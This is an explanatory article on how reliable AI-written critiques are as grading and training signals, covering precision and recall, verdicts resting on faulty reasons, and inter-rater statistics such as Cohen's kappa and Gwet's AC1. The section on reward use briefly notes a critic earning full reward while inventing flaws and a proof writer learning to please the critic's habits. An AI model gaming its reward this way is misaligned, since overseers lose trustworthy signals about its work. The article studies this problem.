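# The reliability of AI-written critiques as training and evaluation signals

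## What an AI critique is and how it is used

An AI critique is a text in which a language model names one or more faults in a piece of work. The work is usually something that model or another one wrote, such as a summary, a proof, a block of code, or an answer to a medical question. Developers use critiques to measure how good a model's outputs are. They also use them to train models, either directly or by showing the critiques to people before they grade the work.

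Models learn much of their behaviour from human judgements of their outputs, but long programs and summaries of unread texts are slow for people to check, and sometimes people cannot check them at all. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques that would help. They openly assumed that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, much as confirming a bug is easier than finding it. If that is right, two competent people who read the same critique should mostly agree on whether it is correct. The more often they agree, the more critiques can be relied on as grades or training material.

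An example from the same work shows the parts. A short story describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and it ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", after the video game character. The task is to summarise the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, then describes the king and the narrator. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The answer is the output, and whoever wrote the critique, model or person, is the critic. This critique makes one claim, which is a single criticism of one fault. A person who decides whether the claim is correct is a rater, and a model that does so is an AI judge.

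Most critiques make several claims, so a single label for the whole text is awkward. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) imagine two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also reports a problem that doesn't exist, while the other makes two trivial remarks. The first is arguably more useful despite its error. Researchers therefore tend to assess each claim separately. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and the AI reviews, which were limited to five, contained 4.2.

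A critic's accuracy depends a good deal on whether it is measured per claim or per review. The scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's claims correct. If a review makes four claims and errors are independent, which is a simplification, only about 55% of such reviews would have no incorrect claims (0.862 to the fourth power).

### Four questions about a claim

"Is this critique right?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

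Kim and colleagues count a claim as correct if the problem exists in the paper, rather than in a misreading of it, and the claim states it clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 made an incorrect claim about a paper on future air quality in China. It objected that the study had not corrected for a known tendency of climate models to underestimate fine-particle pollution. The tendency is real, but, as the expert rater pointed out, the paper describes a calibration against observed data in lines 489 to 496.

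A critique can make a true claim that is worthless to the person who receives it. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis choices well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. An expert agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material in-house and nobody expects them to publish it.

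A claim in a critique may be correct and important but lack supporting evidence such as a quotation, a line number or a test case. The rater must then redo the critic's work, so the critique no longer saves the effort that justified using it. Kim and colleagues have raters judge correctness first, then importance only for claims they consider correct, and then evidence only for correct claims they consider at least marginally important. Of 908 claims that two scientists rated, 743 remained for the comparison on importance and 583 for the comparison on evidence. A claim therefore drops out of the later comparisons if the raters disagree about whether the fault exists.

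Checking a critique's claims one by one cannot show whether it missed something worse, because that question concerns the critique as a whole. McAleese and colleagues asked their raters whether a critique had left out any clear and severe problem. To answer, a rater has to examine the output independently, which is the work the critique was meant to save. The Minecraft critique does well on the other three questions: the answer does omit the game, the task was about the setting, and the story names Minecraft. Its result on this question is more doubtful, because two of the answer's three sentences describe the king and the narrator instead of the setting, and a strict rater could well call that the larger fault.

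### Precision and recall

Two ratios put numbers on these questions. Precision is the share of a critique's claims that are correct. Recall is the share of the output's faults that the critique names. Suppose a program has ten known bugs and a critic makes five claims: three match known bugs, one identifies a real bug that nobody had listed, and one is false. Precision is 4/5 and recall is 3/10. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

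F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives 0.48 / 1.1, or about 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a critic cannot earn a high F1 by making one safe claim or by listing every conceivable fault.

Measuring a critique's precision requires only a judgement on each of its claims, but measuring recall requires a list of the faults in the work. Such a list can be incomplete, as the unlisted bug in the example shows. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures both by splitting critiques into their smallest pieces of information. It uses a critique by GPT-4 as the list, so its recall score measures how much of GPT-4's critique another critique covers.

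Kim and colleagues took their reference criticisms from human reviewers, keeping only those that two raters had found correct, significant and well supported. They also made precision stricter by counting a claim only if it passed all three tests, and they used an AI judge for the scoring. GPT-5.4 reached 94% precision and 27% recall; Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 53% and 38%. Low recall is partly expected, since one human reviewer repeats only about a quarter of another's criticisms of the same paper, and the cap of five claims also held it down. With a cap of fifteen, GPT-5.4 reached 42% recall with 95% precision. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had found that longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks, so whether more complete critiques are less precise seems to depend on the critic.

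### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Many critics end with a verdict, such as a score, a recommendation to accept or reject, or a choice between two outputs. Researchers have mostly checked these verdicts because they are easy to compare with human labels. The reasons need to be checked separately, because a correct verdict can rest on faulty ones. In an example from *Judging the Justification* (2026), an AI judge compared two answers estimating how long a journey takes. One gave 6.62 hours, and the other gave about five minutes because of a unit conversion error. The judge correctly preferred the first answer, but in one of its two sampled judgements it also wrote that "about 5 minutes" was factually correct and based its preference largely on presentation.

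A critique can also fail less obviously, by giving reasons that are irrelevant rather than false. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices and reasons of 19 models with those of human experts. In one task, the models chose between two sets of advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the set that the human expert preferred. The expert gave four reasons, including that the other set never names the product and exceeds the limit. o3 matched three of these reasons, while o3-mini matched none and instead praised the preferred set for its emoji and for a heading containing "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. The best models in the comparison matched only around 40% of the human reasons.

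Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, estimate that 20 to 30% of correct choices between two answers come with a flawed critique, with higher figures for some models. They counted a critique as flawed when another model judged it too unlike a human critique, so the estimate may include true criticisms that the human had not made. Their explanation is still persuasive. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so a model can choose correctly despite a flawed critique. In mathematics a faulty derivation rarely gives the right number, and they found almost no correct answers with faulty reasoning there.

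### Five uses, and what a wrong claim costs in each

The simplest use of an AI critique is to grade work in an evaluation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. If the critic falsely claims to find an error, a sound proof loses marks. Scattered mistakes like this mostly make it harder to tell which of two models is better, but a critic that keeps objecting to one model's habits can reverse the result of the comparison.

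Critiques also help human graders. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code for the people whose ratings went into training. A grader who recognises a bad claim can discard it, as the contractors in the study often did, and lose only a few minutes. Believing the claim does more harm. Saunders and colleagues worried that their labellers sometimes accepted invalid critiques, and McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs can lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

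A third use of AI critiques is as examples for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen text so that it becomes more likely to write similar text. *MuseCritic* (2026) describes a model that learned to review songs from critiques by Gemini 3 Pro. Two music experts listened to each song and rejected critiques with unsupported claims. Gemini rewrote the rejected critiques for another round of review, and the final set contained 2,199 critiques. One wrong claim among thousands probably has little effect, but a recurring type of wrong claim is more serious because the new model will learn to repeat it.

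When a critique is used for revision, a model receives it along with the original answer and writes a new one. The revised Minecraft answer says that the story is "set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft". *Critique-RL* (2025) distinguishes two things a critic must do, which are to judge whether the answer is right and to give feedback that helps fix it. One form of feedback in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) does only the first, by stating that a solution is incorrect. A false claim in a critique can lead the model to change a passage that was sound. However, this harms only that one answer, and a developer who keeps both versions can compare them.

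The last use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and is trained to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model is a second model that supplies the number, usually after learning to predict human ratings. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the critic is the reward model for the system that writes the proofs, and its critiques also guide the revision of those proofs. Wrong claims in a critique probably do the most harm in this use, because training favours outputs that score well even when the score is wrong. The proof writer learns to avoid sound steps that the critic regularly objects to, and gets no extra reward for closing gaps that the critic regularly overlooks.

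Critics are also trained with rewards, which causes problems when a critic's verdict is right but its reasons are wrong. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) rewards a critic only for its final verdict, because no reference critiques exist for the individual steps. Shao and colleagues noticed that under such a scheme a critic can receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They added a second model that rates whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the critic's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the critic's scores. The second model both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

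### Reliability and validity

Measuring how many claims are wrong requires labels from raters. A label is reliable if another rater with the same instructions would give it too, and valid if it is true. *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio's survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics, treats reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity. When a claim has a definite answer, this is because one rater must be wrong if one accepts the claim and another rejects it.

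Agreement between raters does not guarantee that their labels are correct. Two raters who both skipped lines 489 to 496 of the air-quality paper would both accept the claim about the missing correction, and both would be wrong. Any source of error that raters share can produce this result, such as a gap in knowledge, an ambiguous instruction or a tendency to trust confident prose.

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The models were judging responses, not critiques, but there is little reason to expect a different result for critiques. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust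 the Results* (2026) adds that a judge can score high on standard measures of agreement and still lead researchers to report differences that do not exist.

Establishing validity requires evidence from outside the raters, such as a planted bug or a line in the paper that settles the matter. Such evidence is available for many claims about whether a fault is real, but it is much harder to find for claims about whether a fault matters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether an answer expressed suitable uncertainty, but the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, and nothing in the answers shows which of them had the right standard. Similarly, the CERN complaint was irrelevant because particle physicists consider it irrelevant. For claims of this kind, agreement among qualified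 raters is almost the only evidence available.

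## Agreement statistics for judgements of critiques

When two raters label the same claims as correct or incorrect, the obvious summary is percent agreement, the share of claims to which both give the same label. For critiques, this figure can overstate the raters' reliability. Good critics are right most of the time, so two raters who accept nearly every claim will agree on nearly every claim, even if they never reject the same one. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that allow for this, but their values can differ widely because they rest on different assumptions. For one set of labels described below, one coefficient is 0.12 and another is 0.81.

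### From counts to coefficients

Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists label 340 claims from AI reviews. They report 87.6% agreement on correctness, a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.84. Both scientists must have accepted 273 of the claims, because that many went on to the comparison on importance. Agreement of 87.6% means 298 matching labels, so both scientists rejected 25 claims and disagreed on the remaining 42.

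Write c for the number of claims that both raters accept, i for the number that both reject, s for the number on which they split, and n for the total. Then

percent agreement = (c + i) / n = (273 + 25) / 340 = 0.876

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, in an article titled *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales*. It measures how far the observed agreement, Po, exceeds an expected agreement, Pe, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

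kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Cohen's Pe is the agreement that would result if the two raters labelled independently of each other, each keeping their own share of "correct" labels. With shares p1 and p2,

Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

If the 42 split claims divide evenly, each rater accepted 294 of the 340 claims, a share of 0.865. Pe is then 0.865² + 0.135², or 0.766, and kappa is 0.47, which matches the published value. The even division is an assumption, but it can't be far wrong, since a division more uneven than 29 to 13 would give a kappa that rounds to 0.48.

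AC1 comes from a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a rater knows the right label for some items and guesses on the others, as if tossing a coin. When at least one of two raters is guessing, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that somebody guesses. Nobody can observe that probability. Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "correct" among all the labels from both raters. This equals 1 when the labels divide evenly, as coin tosses would, and approaches 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Hence

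Pe = 2p(1 − p)

and the rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. With p at 0.865, Pe is 0.234 and AC1 is (0.876 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234), or 0.84, again as published.

The word "chance" is a little misleading here. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, the baseline is not something anyone observes separately, because it follows from a particular model of how people would have labelled without the agreement of interest. The two baselines in this example, 0.766 and 0.234, add up to 1, and this is no accident. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, show that when two raters have the same share of "correct" labels, Gwet's baseline is exactly the rate at which they would *disagree* if they labelled independently. The consequence is easier to see after rearranging the common formula:

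coefficient = 1 − (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)

Both coefficients are calculated from the same 12.4% disagreement. Kappa is 1 − 0.124/0.234 = 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, and AC1 is 1 − 0.124/0.766 = 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes the baseline at one half whatever the labels look like:

PABAK = 2 × Po − 1

This gives 0.75 for the AI-written claims. With two labels, it equals the G-index, which Holley and Guilford proposed in 1964. It is only a rescaling of percent agreement, so either can be calculated from the other.

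Specific agreement drops the idea of a single summary and treats each label separately:

agreement on "correct" = 2c / (2c + s) = 546 / 588 = 0.93

agreement on "incorrect" = 2i / (2i + s) = 50 / 92 = 0.54

The second figure means that if one scientist rejected an AI-written claim, there is a 54% chance that the other did too. None of the coefficients above shows this, though it is often what a developer most wants to know, since the purpose of checking critiques is largely to find the wrong claims.

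The same scientists labelled 568 claims from human reviews and agreed on 84.7% of them. The same arithmetic gives 470 claims that both accepted, 11 that both rejected and 87 on which they disagreed.

| | AI-written claims | Human-written claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept / both reject / split | 273 / 25 / 42 | 470 / 11 / 87 |
| Percent agreement | 87.6% | 84.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.12 |
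| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| PABAK | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 93% | 92% |
| Agreement on "incorrect" | 54% | 20% |

Measured by percent agreement or AC1, the scientists judged human criticisms almost as consistently as AI ones. Kappa was far lower for the human criticisms because the scientists rarely agreed on which ones were incorrect. When one scientist rejected a human reviewer's claim, the other accepted it four times out of five.

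With two labels and equally strict raters, kappa is the sum of the two specific agreements minus 1, so the kappas in the table are 0.93 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.47 and 0.92 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.12. Percent agreement is an average of the specific agreements that weights each label by how often the raters use it, whereas kappa weights both labels equally. For the human-written claims, "correct" gets 90% of the weight in percent agreement and "incorrect" gets 10%, so near-total disagreement about which claims are wrong barely lowers percent agreement.

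### The kappa paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti named the problem in a 1990 article, *High agreement but low kappa*, which described two paradoxes. In the better-known one, raters agree on most items but kappa is low because one label is so common that Pe is nearly as high as Po. The human-written claims are an example, with Po at 0.847 and Pe at 0.827.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which describes a system for tracking AI harms through social media posts, contains an extreme case. Two annotators checked samples of the system's output and judged most items correct. In some samples, one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was 0.000. When one rater accepts every item, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance (Pe) both equal the share of items the other rater accepts, so kappa is zero whether the two agreed on 60% of items or 99%.

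The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when one rater is consistently stricter than the other. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* notes that unbalanced totals can produce a higher kappa than balanced ones. If the same rater had rejected the claim in all 87 splits over human-written claims, percent agreement would still be 84.7%, but kappa would rise from 0.12 to 0.17. Scott's pi, an older coefficient from 1955, avoids this by using the pooled share p for both raters, and it is 0.12 regardless of which rater rejects in each split.

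Kappa can also vary widely with the material being rated, even when the raters' skill is constant. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, on true and false claims alike, and whose errors are independent will agree on 82% of claims (0.9² + 0.1²), whatever share of the claims is true. Using Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.64 when half the claims are true, 0.39 when 90% are, and 0.25 when 95% are, while their AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.74 to 0.76. As a critic improves and more of its claims are true, its raters' kappa will therefore tend to fall, even if they check just as carefully as before.

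### The dispute over AC1

Gwet considers this instability reason enough to replace kappa, because the raters in the example have not become worse and a measure of their reliability should not fall sharply. In his own example, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they split on 7, and they never both say no. Agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 for the same table is 0.94.

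*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) reached the same view by simulation. It tested a range of coefficients on more than a million two-by-two tables and found that kappa estimated agreement poorly, while AC1 led to the fewest wrong statistical decisions. This result depends heavily on the benchmark, the G-index, which is a function of percent agreement alone. Judging other coefficients by their closeness to it assumes that prevalence should not matter, which is the point in dispute. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*, make a more modest argument from simulations. They found that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa-type coefficients do, and they recommend it when skewed labels and small samples make kappa unstable.

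Kappa's defenders reply that it is low for a good reason. Kraemer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve for any measure "in a very homogeneous population", a passage that *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes against Gwet. If nearly all the claims are true, there is little real variation for raters to detect, and their mistakes make up a larger part of the variation in their labels. When 95% of claims are true, each of the imaginary raters with 90% accuracy rejects 14% of the claims, and about two thirds of those rejections are mistaken. The raters are as skilled as before, but the label "incorrect" is much less informative, and the fall in kappa reflects that.

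Vach and Gerke also ask how high AC1 can be when raters show no useful agreement. They take two raters who each accept 90% of items. These raters can disagree on at most 20% of items, which happens when each rejects a different tenth. Kappa is then −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias as the distance from a "true" reliability that he had defined within his own model of guessing, so it was to be expected that his coefficient would come closer.

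Their criticism applies directly to the scientists' labels. If both raters had accepted 90.4% of the human-written claims at random, without reading them, they would have agreed on 82.7% of claims and reached an AC1 of 0.79. The scientists accepted claims at the same rate and reached 0.81. For the AI-written claims, random acceptance at the actual rate would give an AC1 of 0.69, compared with the scientists' 0.84. We therefore cannot tell from an AC1 above 0.8 alone whether raters distinguished good claims from bad with some success or did hardly any better than random acceptance at the same rate.

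Gwet's example has the same weakness. His two raters said no seven times in total, but never about the same person. Their ratings work well enough for estimating how common the trait is, since both put it above 95%, but they don't corroborate each other on which few people lack it.

For critiques, the objection to AC1 seems more serious than the objection to kappa, though neither coefficient is simply wrong. A low kappa at least prompts the reader to look at the rare label. It is still hard to interpret, because it can come from raters with little skill or from skilled raters who had few false claims to find. Publishing the counts c, i and s, or the specific agreements and n, removes most of this difficulty and takes no more space than publishing two conflicting coefficients.

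Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main coefficient because of the paradox, but also reported kappa and percent agreement. Their question about evidence shows that a high AC1 can hide low agreement on the rarer rating. For 230 AI-written claims, the scientists agreed 94.3% of the time on whether the supporting evidence was sufficient, with an AC1 of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.29. Only one set of counts fits all of these figures: 214 claims that both scientists rated well supported, 3 that both rated "requires more evidence" and 13 on which they split. Of the 19 "requires more evidence" ratings, then, only 6 (32%) matched the other scientist's rating.

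### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Researchers usually describe a coefficient in words, nearly always taken from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch. On their scale, a kappa of zero or less is poor, up to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and 0.81 to 1.00 is almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended the scale to practitioners as a useful guideline. The cut-offs are not based on any study of what goes wrong at a given level of agreement.

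Other fields use different cut-offs for agreement. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of risk assessments in Dutch secure youth care, used a stricter scale on which moderate agreement runs from 0.50 to 0.75. On that scale, the 0.47 for AI-written claims would count as poor.

A greater problem is that the label for the same raters' agreement can change with prevalence. The imaginary raters with 90% accuracy have substantial agreement when half the claims are true, but only fair agreement when 90% are. Readers need to know how many claims were false to interpret a paper's report of "moderate agreement".

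The Landis and Koch labels are even less reliable when researchers apply them to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied the scale to two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their agreement was moderate by kappa (0.565) and substantial by AC1 (0.757). Landis and Koch devised their scale for kappa, and AC1 is nearly always larger, so Vach and Gerke argue against applying the labels to it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

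Kim and colleagues give verbal labels to both kappa and AC1. The two labels are "moderate" and "almost perfect" for agreement on AI-written claims, and "slight" and "almost perfect" for human-written claims. They summarise agreement on importance, for human and AI claims combined, as moderate, based on an AC1 of 0.44. Kappa for the same judgements is 0.31, or fair.

### Severity, scores and preferences

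Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which is reasonable for correct against incorrect. Severity is different, because its levels have an order. A rater who calls a flaw "marginally significant" has not disagreed very strongly with one who calls it "significant", and certainly less than one who calls it "not significant". For such scales Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed partial credit:

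weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × expected share)

The sums run over all combinations of labels, and w is the penalty for each. Linear weights use the number of steps between two labels. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, so on a three-level scale a disagreement between the extremes carries four times the penalty of one between neighbours.

Weighting can change kappa a great deal. If two raters use three levels equally often and agree on 60% of claims, their unweighted kappa is 0.40. Quadratic weighting raises it to 0.70 if every disagreement is between neighbouring levels, and lowers it to −0.20 if every disagreement is between the extremes. Kim and colleagues report 59.3% agreement on the importance of AI-written claims, a kappa of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.45. These figures are consistent with unweighted coefficients, so they probably don't measure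 how far apart the scientists' ratings were when they disagreed.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, choose the coefficient by type of question, using unweighted kappa for yes-or-no criteria and quadratic weighted kappa for ordered ones. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and compared its grades with reference labels. On the four ordered criteria, the model matched the reference grade exactly 38 to 58% of the time and was within one step of it 85 to 93% of the time. Quadratic kappa for one of these, how natural the reply sounded, was 0.72. Factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, had an unweighted kappa of 0.64 and 87% exact agreement. The higher kappa for naturalness does not show that the model judged it better than accuracy, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against comparing across types in this way.

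Weighting kappa does not remove the paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the legal reasoning that a model had extracted from court decisions. On several ordered scales, nearly all the ratings fell in one category, and weighted kappa was erratic and sometimes negative. By contrast, linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 for a count of citation problems, whose values were well spread out. For the skewed scales, the paper relies on AC2, Gwet's weighted version of AC1, which is open to the same objections as AC1.

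Fleiss's kappa, which extends Scott's pi, is the usual choice for more than two raters. Each claim is scored by the share of all possible pairs of raters who agree on it. If four of five raters accept a claim and one rejects it, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the claim scores 0.6. Po is the average score over all claims, and Pe is calculated from the pooled share of each label, as in Scott's pi. Every claim must have the same number of labels, but different people can rate different claims. This suits critiques of specialist work, where each document may need its own experts. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* generalises the formula to items that belong in several categories at once, such as a claim that concerns both the data and the conclusions.

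Krippendorff's alpha also takes any number of raters, and it tolerates missing labels. It has the form

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement to expect if one paired up all the labels at random. The definition of disagreement can change with the type of data, so the same coefficient covers categories, ordered levels and numbers. For two labels and two raters it is almost identical to Scott's pi: the AI-written claims give 0.47 and the human-written ones 0.12. Alpha therefore shares kappa's sensitivity to prevalence. Its tolerance of missing labels is little help with judgements of importance, where the missing labels belong to the disputed claims and alpha describes agreement about the easier ones.

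Sometimes raters give a critique a numeric score instead, say from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between critiques rather than from differences between raters or leftover error. Suppose one rater gives four critiques the scores 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. Of the ICC's two main versions, the consistency version ignores the constant two-point gap and equals 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts the gap as error and equals 0.45. If both raters score every critique and only the ranking matters, consistency is enough. If a critique must score at least 7 to enter a training set, the gap affects which critiques get in, so the absolute-agreement version is the right one. Like kappa, the ICC falls when the items are similar, because there is less real variance between them.

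When raters say which of two critiques is better, it is usually sufficient to report pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of raters who prefer the same critique. Researchers normally shuffle the order of the critiques, so the better one comes first about half the time. Chance agreement (Pe) is then close to one half, and kappa, AC1 and PABAK are nearly equal. Agreement of 75% corresponds to about 0.5 on all three.

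The choice of labels can change kappa. Suppose two raters each prefer critic X to critic Y in 80% of comparisons, but independently, with no shared view about where Y did better. They agree 68% of the time. If the labels are "first" and "second", kappa is 0.36, because the general preference for X counts as agreement beyond chance. If the labels are "X" and "Y", kappa is 0, because that preference is included in the agreement expected by chance. A developer who wants to know which critic is better overall should use the first figure, while the second is useful for checking whether raters can tell when the better critic has failed.

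### Claims from the same document

The standard formulas for the uncertainty in these coefficients assume that the claims are independent, but claims about the same document rarely are. If one rater has misunderstood the document's method, the pair will disagree on several claims about that method. Raters also differ in strictness, and in most studies a single pair labels everything in a document. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI reviewers also repeated one another fairly often, so the same point could be judged more than once.

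The effect on sample size can be large. A common approximation divides the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of claims per document and r is the correlation between claims from the same document. The 340 AI-written claims came from 27 papers, or about 12.6 per paper. With r at only 0.1, which is an assumption chosen for illustration, the divisor is 2.2, and the 340 claims carry as much information as about 157 independent ones.

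The remedy is to resample whole papers. Each resample consists of 27 papers drawn at random with replacement from the original 27, so some papers appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn paper contributes all its claims, with both raters' labels. The analyst pools these claims, computes kappa or specific agreement from the pooled counts, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pooling is better than averaging a kappa for each paper, because a paper with a dozen claims may contain none that either rater rejects, which leaves kappa undefined.

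Kim and colleagues resampled papers 10,000 times for their main comparisons. For GPT-5.2's share of correct claims, the interval that treats claims as independent runs from 83.4% to 89.7%. The interval from resampling papers runs from 80.7% to 91.2%, about 1.7 times as wide, although some of the difference arises because it gives each paper equal weight.

The agreement figures are similarly uncertain. The 54% agreement on "incorrect" for AI-written claims is based on only 67 claims that at least one scientist rejected. If claims were independent, its 95% interval would be roughly 42% to 67%, and widening that by the same factor of 1.7 gives about 34% to 75%. The corresponding figure of 20% for human-written claims would range from about 3% to 37%. The gap between the two is probably real, but each figure is a rough estimate.

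Significance tests need the same care. Rao and Callison-Burch used an AI judge to grade chemistry answers, each against several criteria. Showing the judge five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. They present the gain as descriptive and do not run the usual test on individual decisions, because several decisions concern the same student's answer, so they are not independent.

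Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula commonly used with Fleiss's kappa, including by the statistics package SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals.

Resampling documents still does not account for the choice of raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance estimation of nominal-scale inter-rater reliability with random selection of raters*, points out that most studies aim to generalise to other raters as well as other items, but the usual estimators account only for the sampling of items. Resampling documents captures part of the variation between raters when different experts label different documents, as in the study of scientific reviews, but none of it when the same two people label every document. The interval then describes only how those two would agree on other documents.

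## Studies in which two experts judge the same critique

The most direct way to test how consistently people can judge a critique is to ask two experts separately whether it is right. Much of the detailed evidence of this kind comes from peer review, in which scientists criticise one another's papers before publication. A review is a list of separate criticisms that specialists can judge, and models now write reviews too. The results may not carry over to critiques of code or proofs, where a rater can often run the program or check the step.

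### A study of 82 papers

The labels in the previous section's worked example come from Kim and colleagues' study of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Each paper had published reviews by human referees and a public copy of the manuscript from before review, so the models could read the same version as the referees. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote one review per paper. They worked as agents that could open files, run the paper's code and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews. The researchers told the models to report only significant problems and warned them that experts would check every claim.

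The researchers divided the human reviews into single claims by hand, using bullet points and markers such as "First". The AI reviews were already divided, with quotations as evidence for each claim. The reviews contained 2,960 claims in total. The 45 raters, including 23 faculty members and 9 doctoral students, picked papers they felt qualified to judge. They spent 469 hours on 3,868 ratings, counting second ratings, or about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the paper.

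A second scientist rated the claims about 27 of the papers. Raters received written guidelines but had no calibration session, in which raters label a few examples and discuss their differences before starting. The figures therefore measure agreement between experts who had only written instructions. The averages include both ratings where two scientists disagreed.

### Correct claims and important claims

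For each paper, the raters also named the best and the worst human review. The table gives averages over papers, so each paper counts equally. The raters scored importance only for correct claims, from 0 (not significant) to 2 (significant). The last column is the share of all claims that were correct, rated 2 for importance, and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Importance | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
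|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more incorrect claims than the best human reviewer, and none differed significantly from the worst one on this measure. But all three scored higher than the best human on importance. GPT-5.2's advantage over the best human in importance and evidence outweighed its lower correctness, so a larger share of its claims passed all three tests. When the raters compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases.

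Both halves of this result depend partly on the design. The raters chose the top-rated human after judging that person's claims, so they were more likely to choose a reviewer whose claims they had just accepted, and 92.3% overstates how well human reviewers do in general. In the 27 papers with two raters, the raters accepted 90.4% of all human claims and 86.5% of all AI claims, a gap of only four points. The importance scores are also hard to compare, because the models were told to leave out minor problems and could list only five, while the human reviewers had no such limit and one made 72 separate points. A reviewer who raises two serious objections and also lists typing errors gets a low average importance score, even though the review is still useful to the author.

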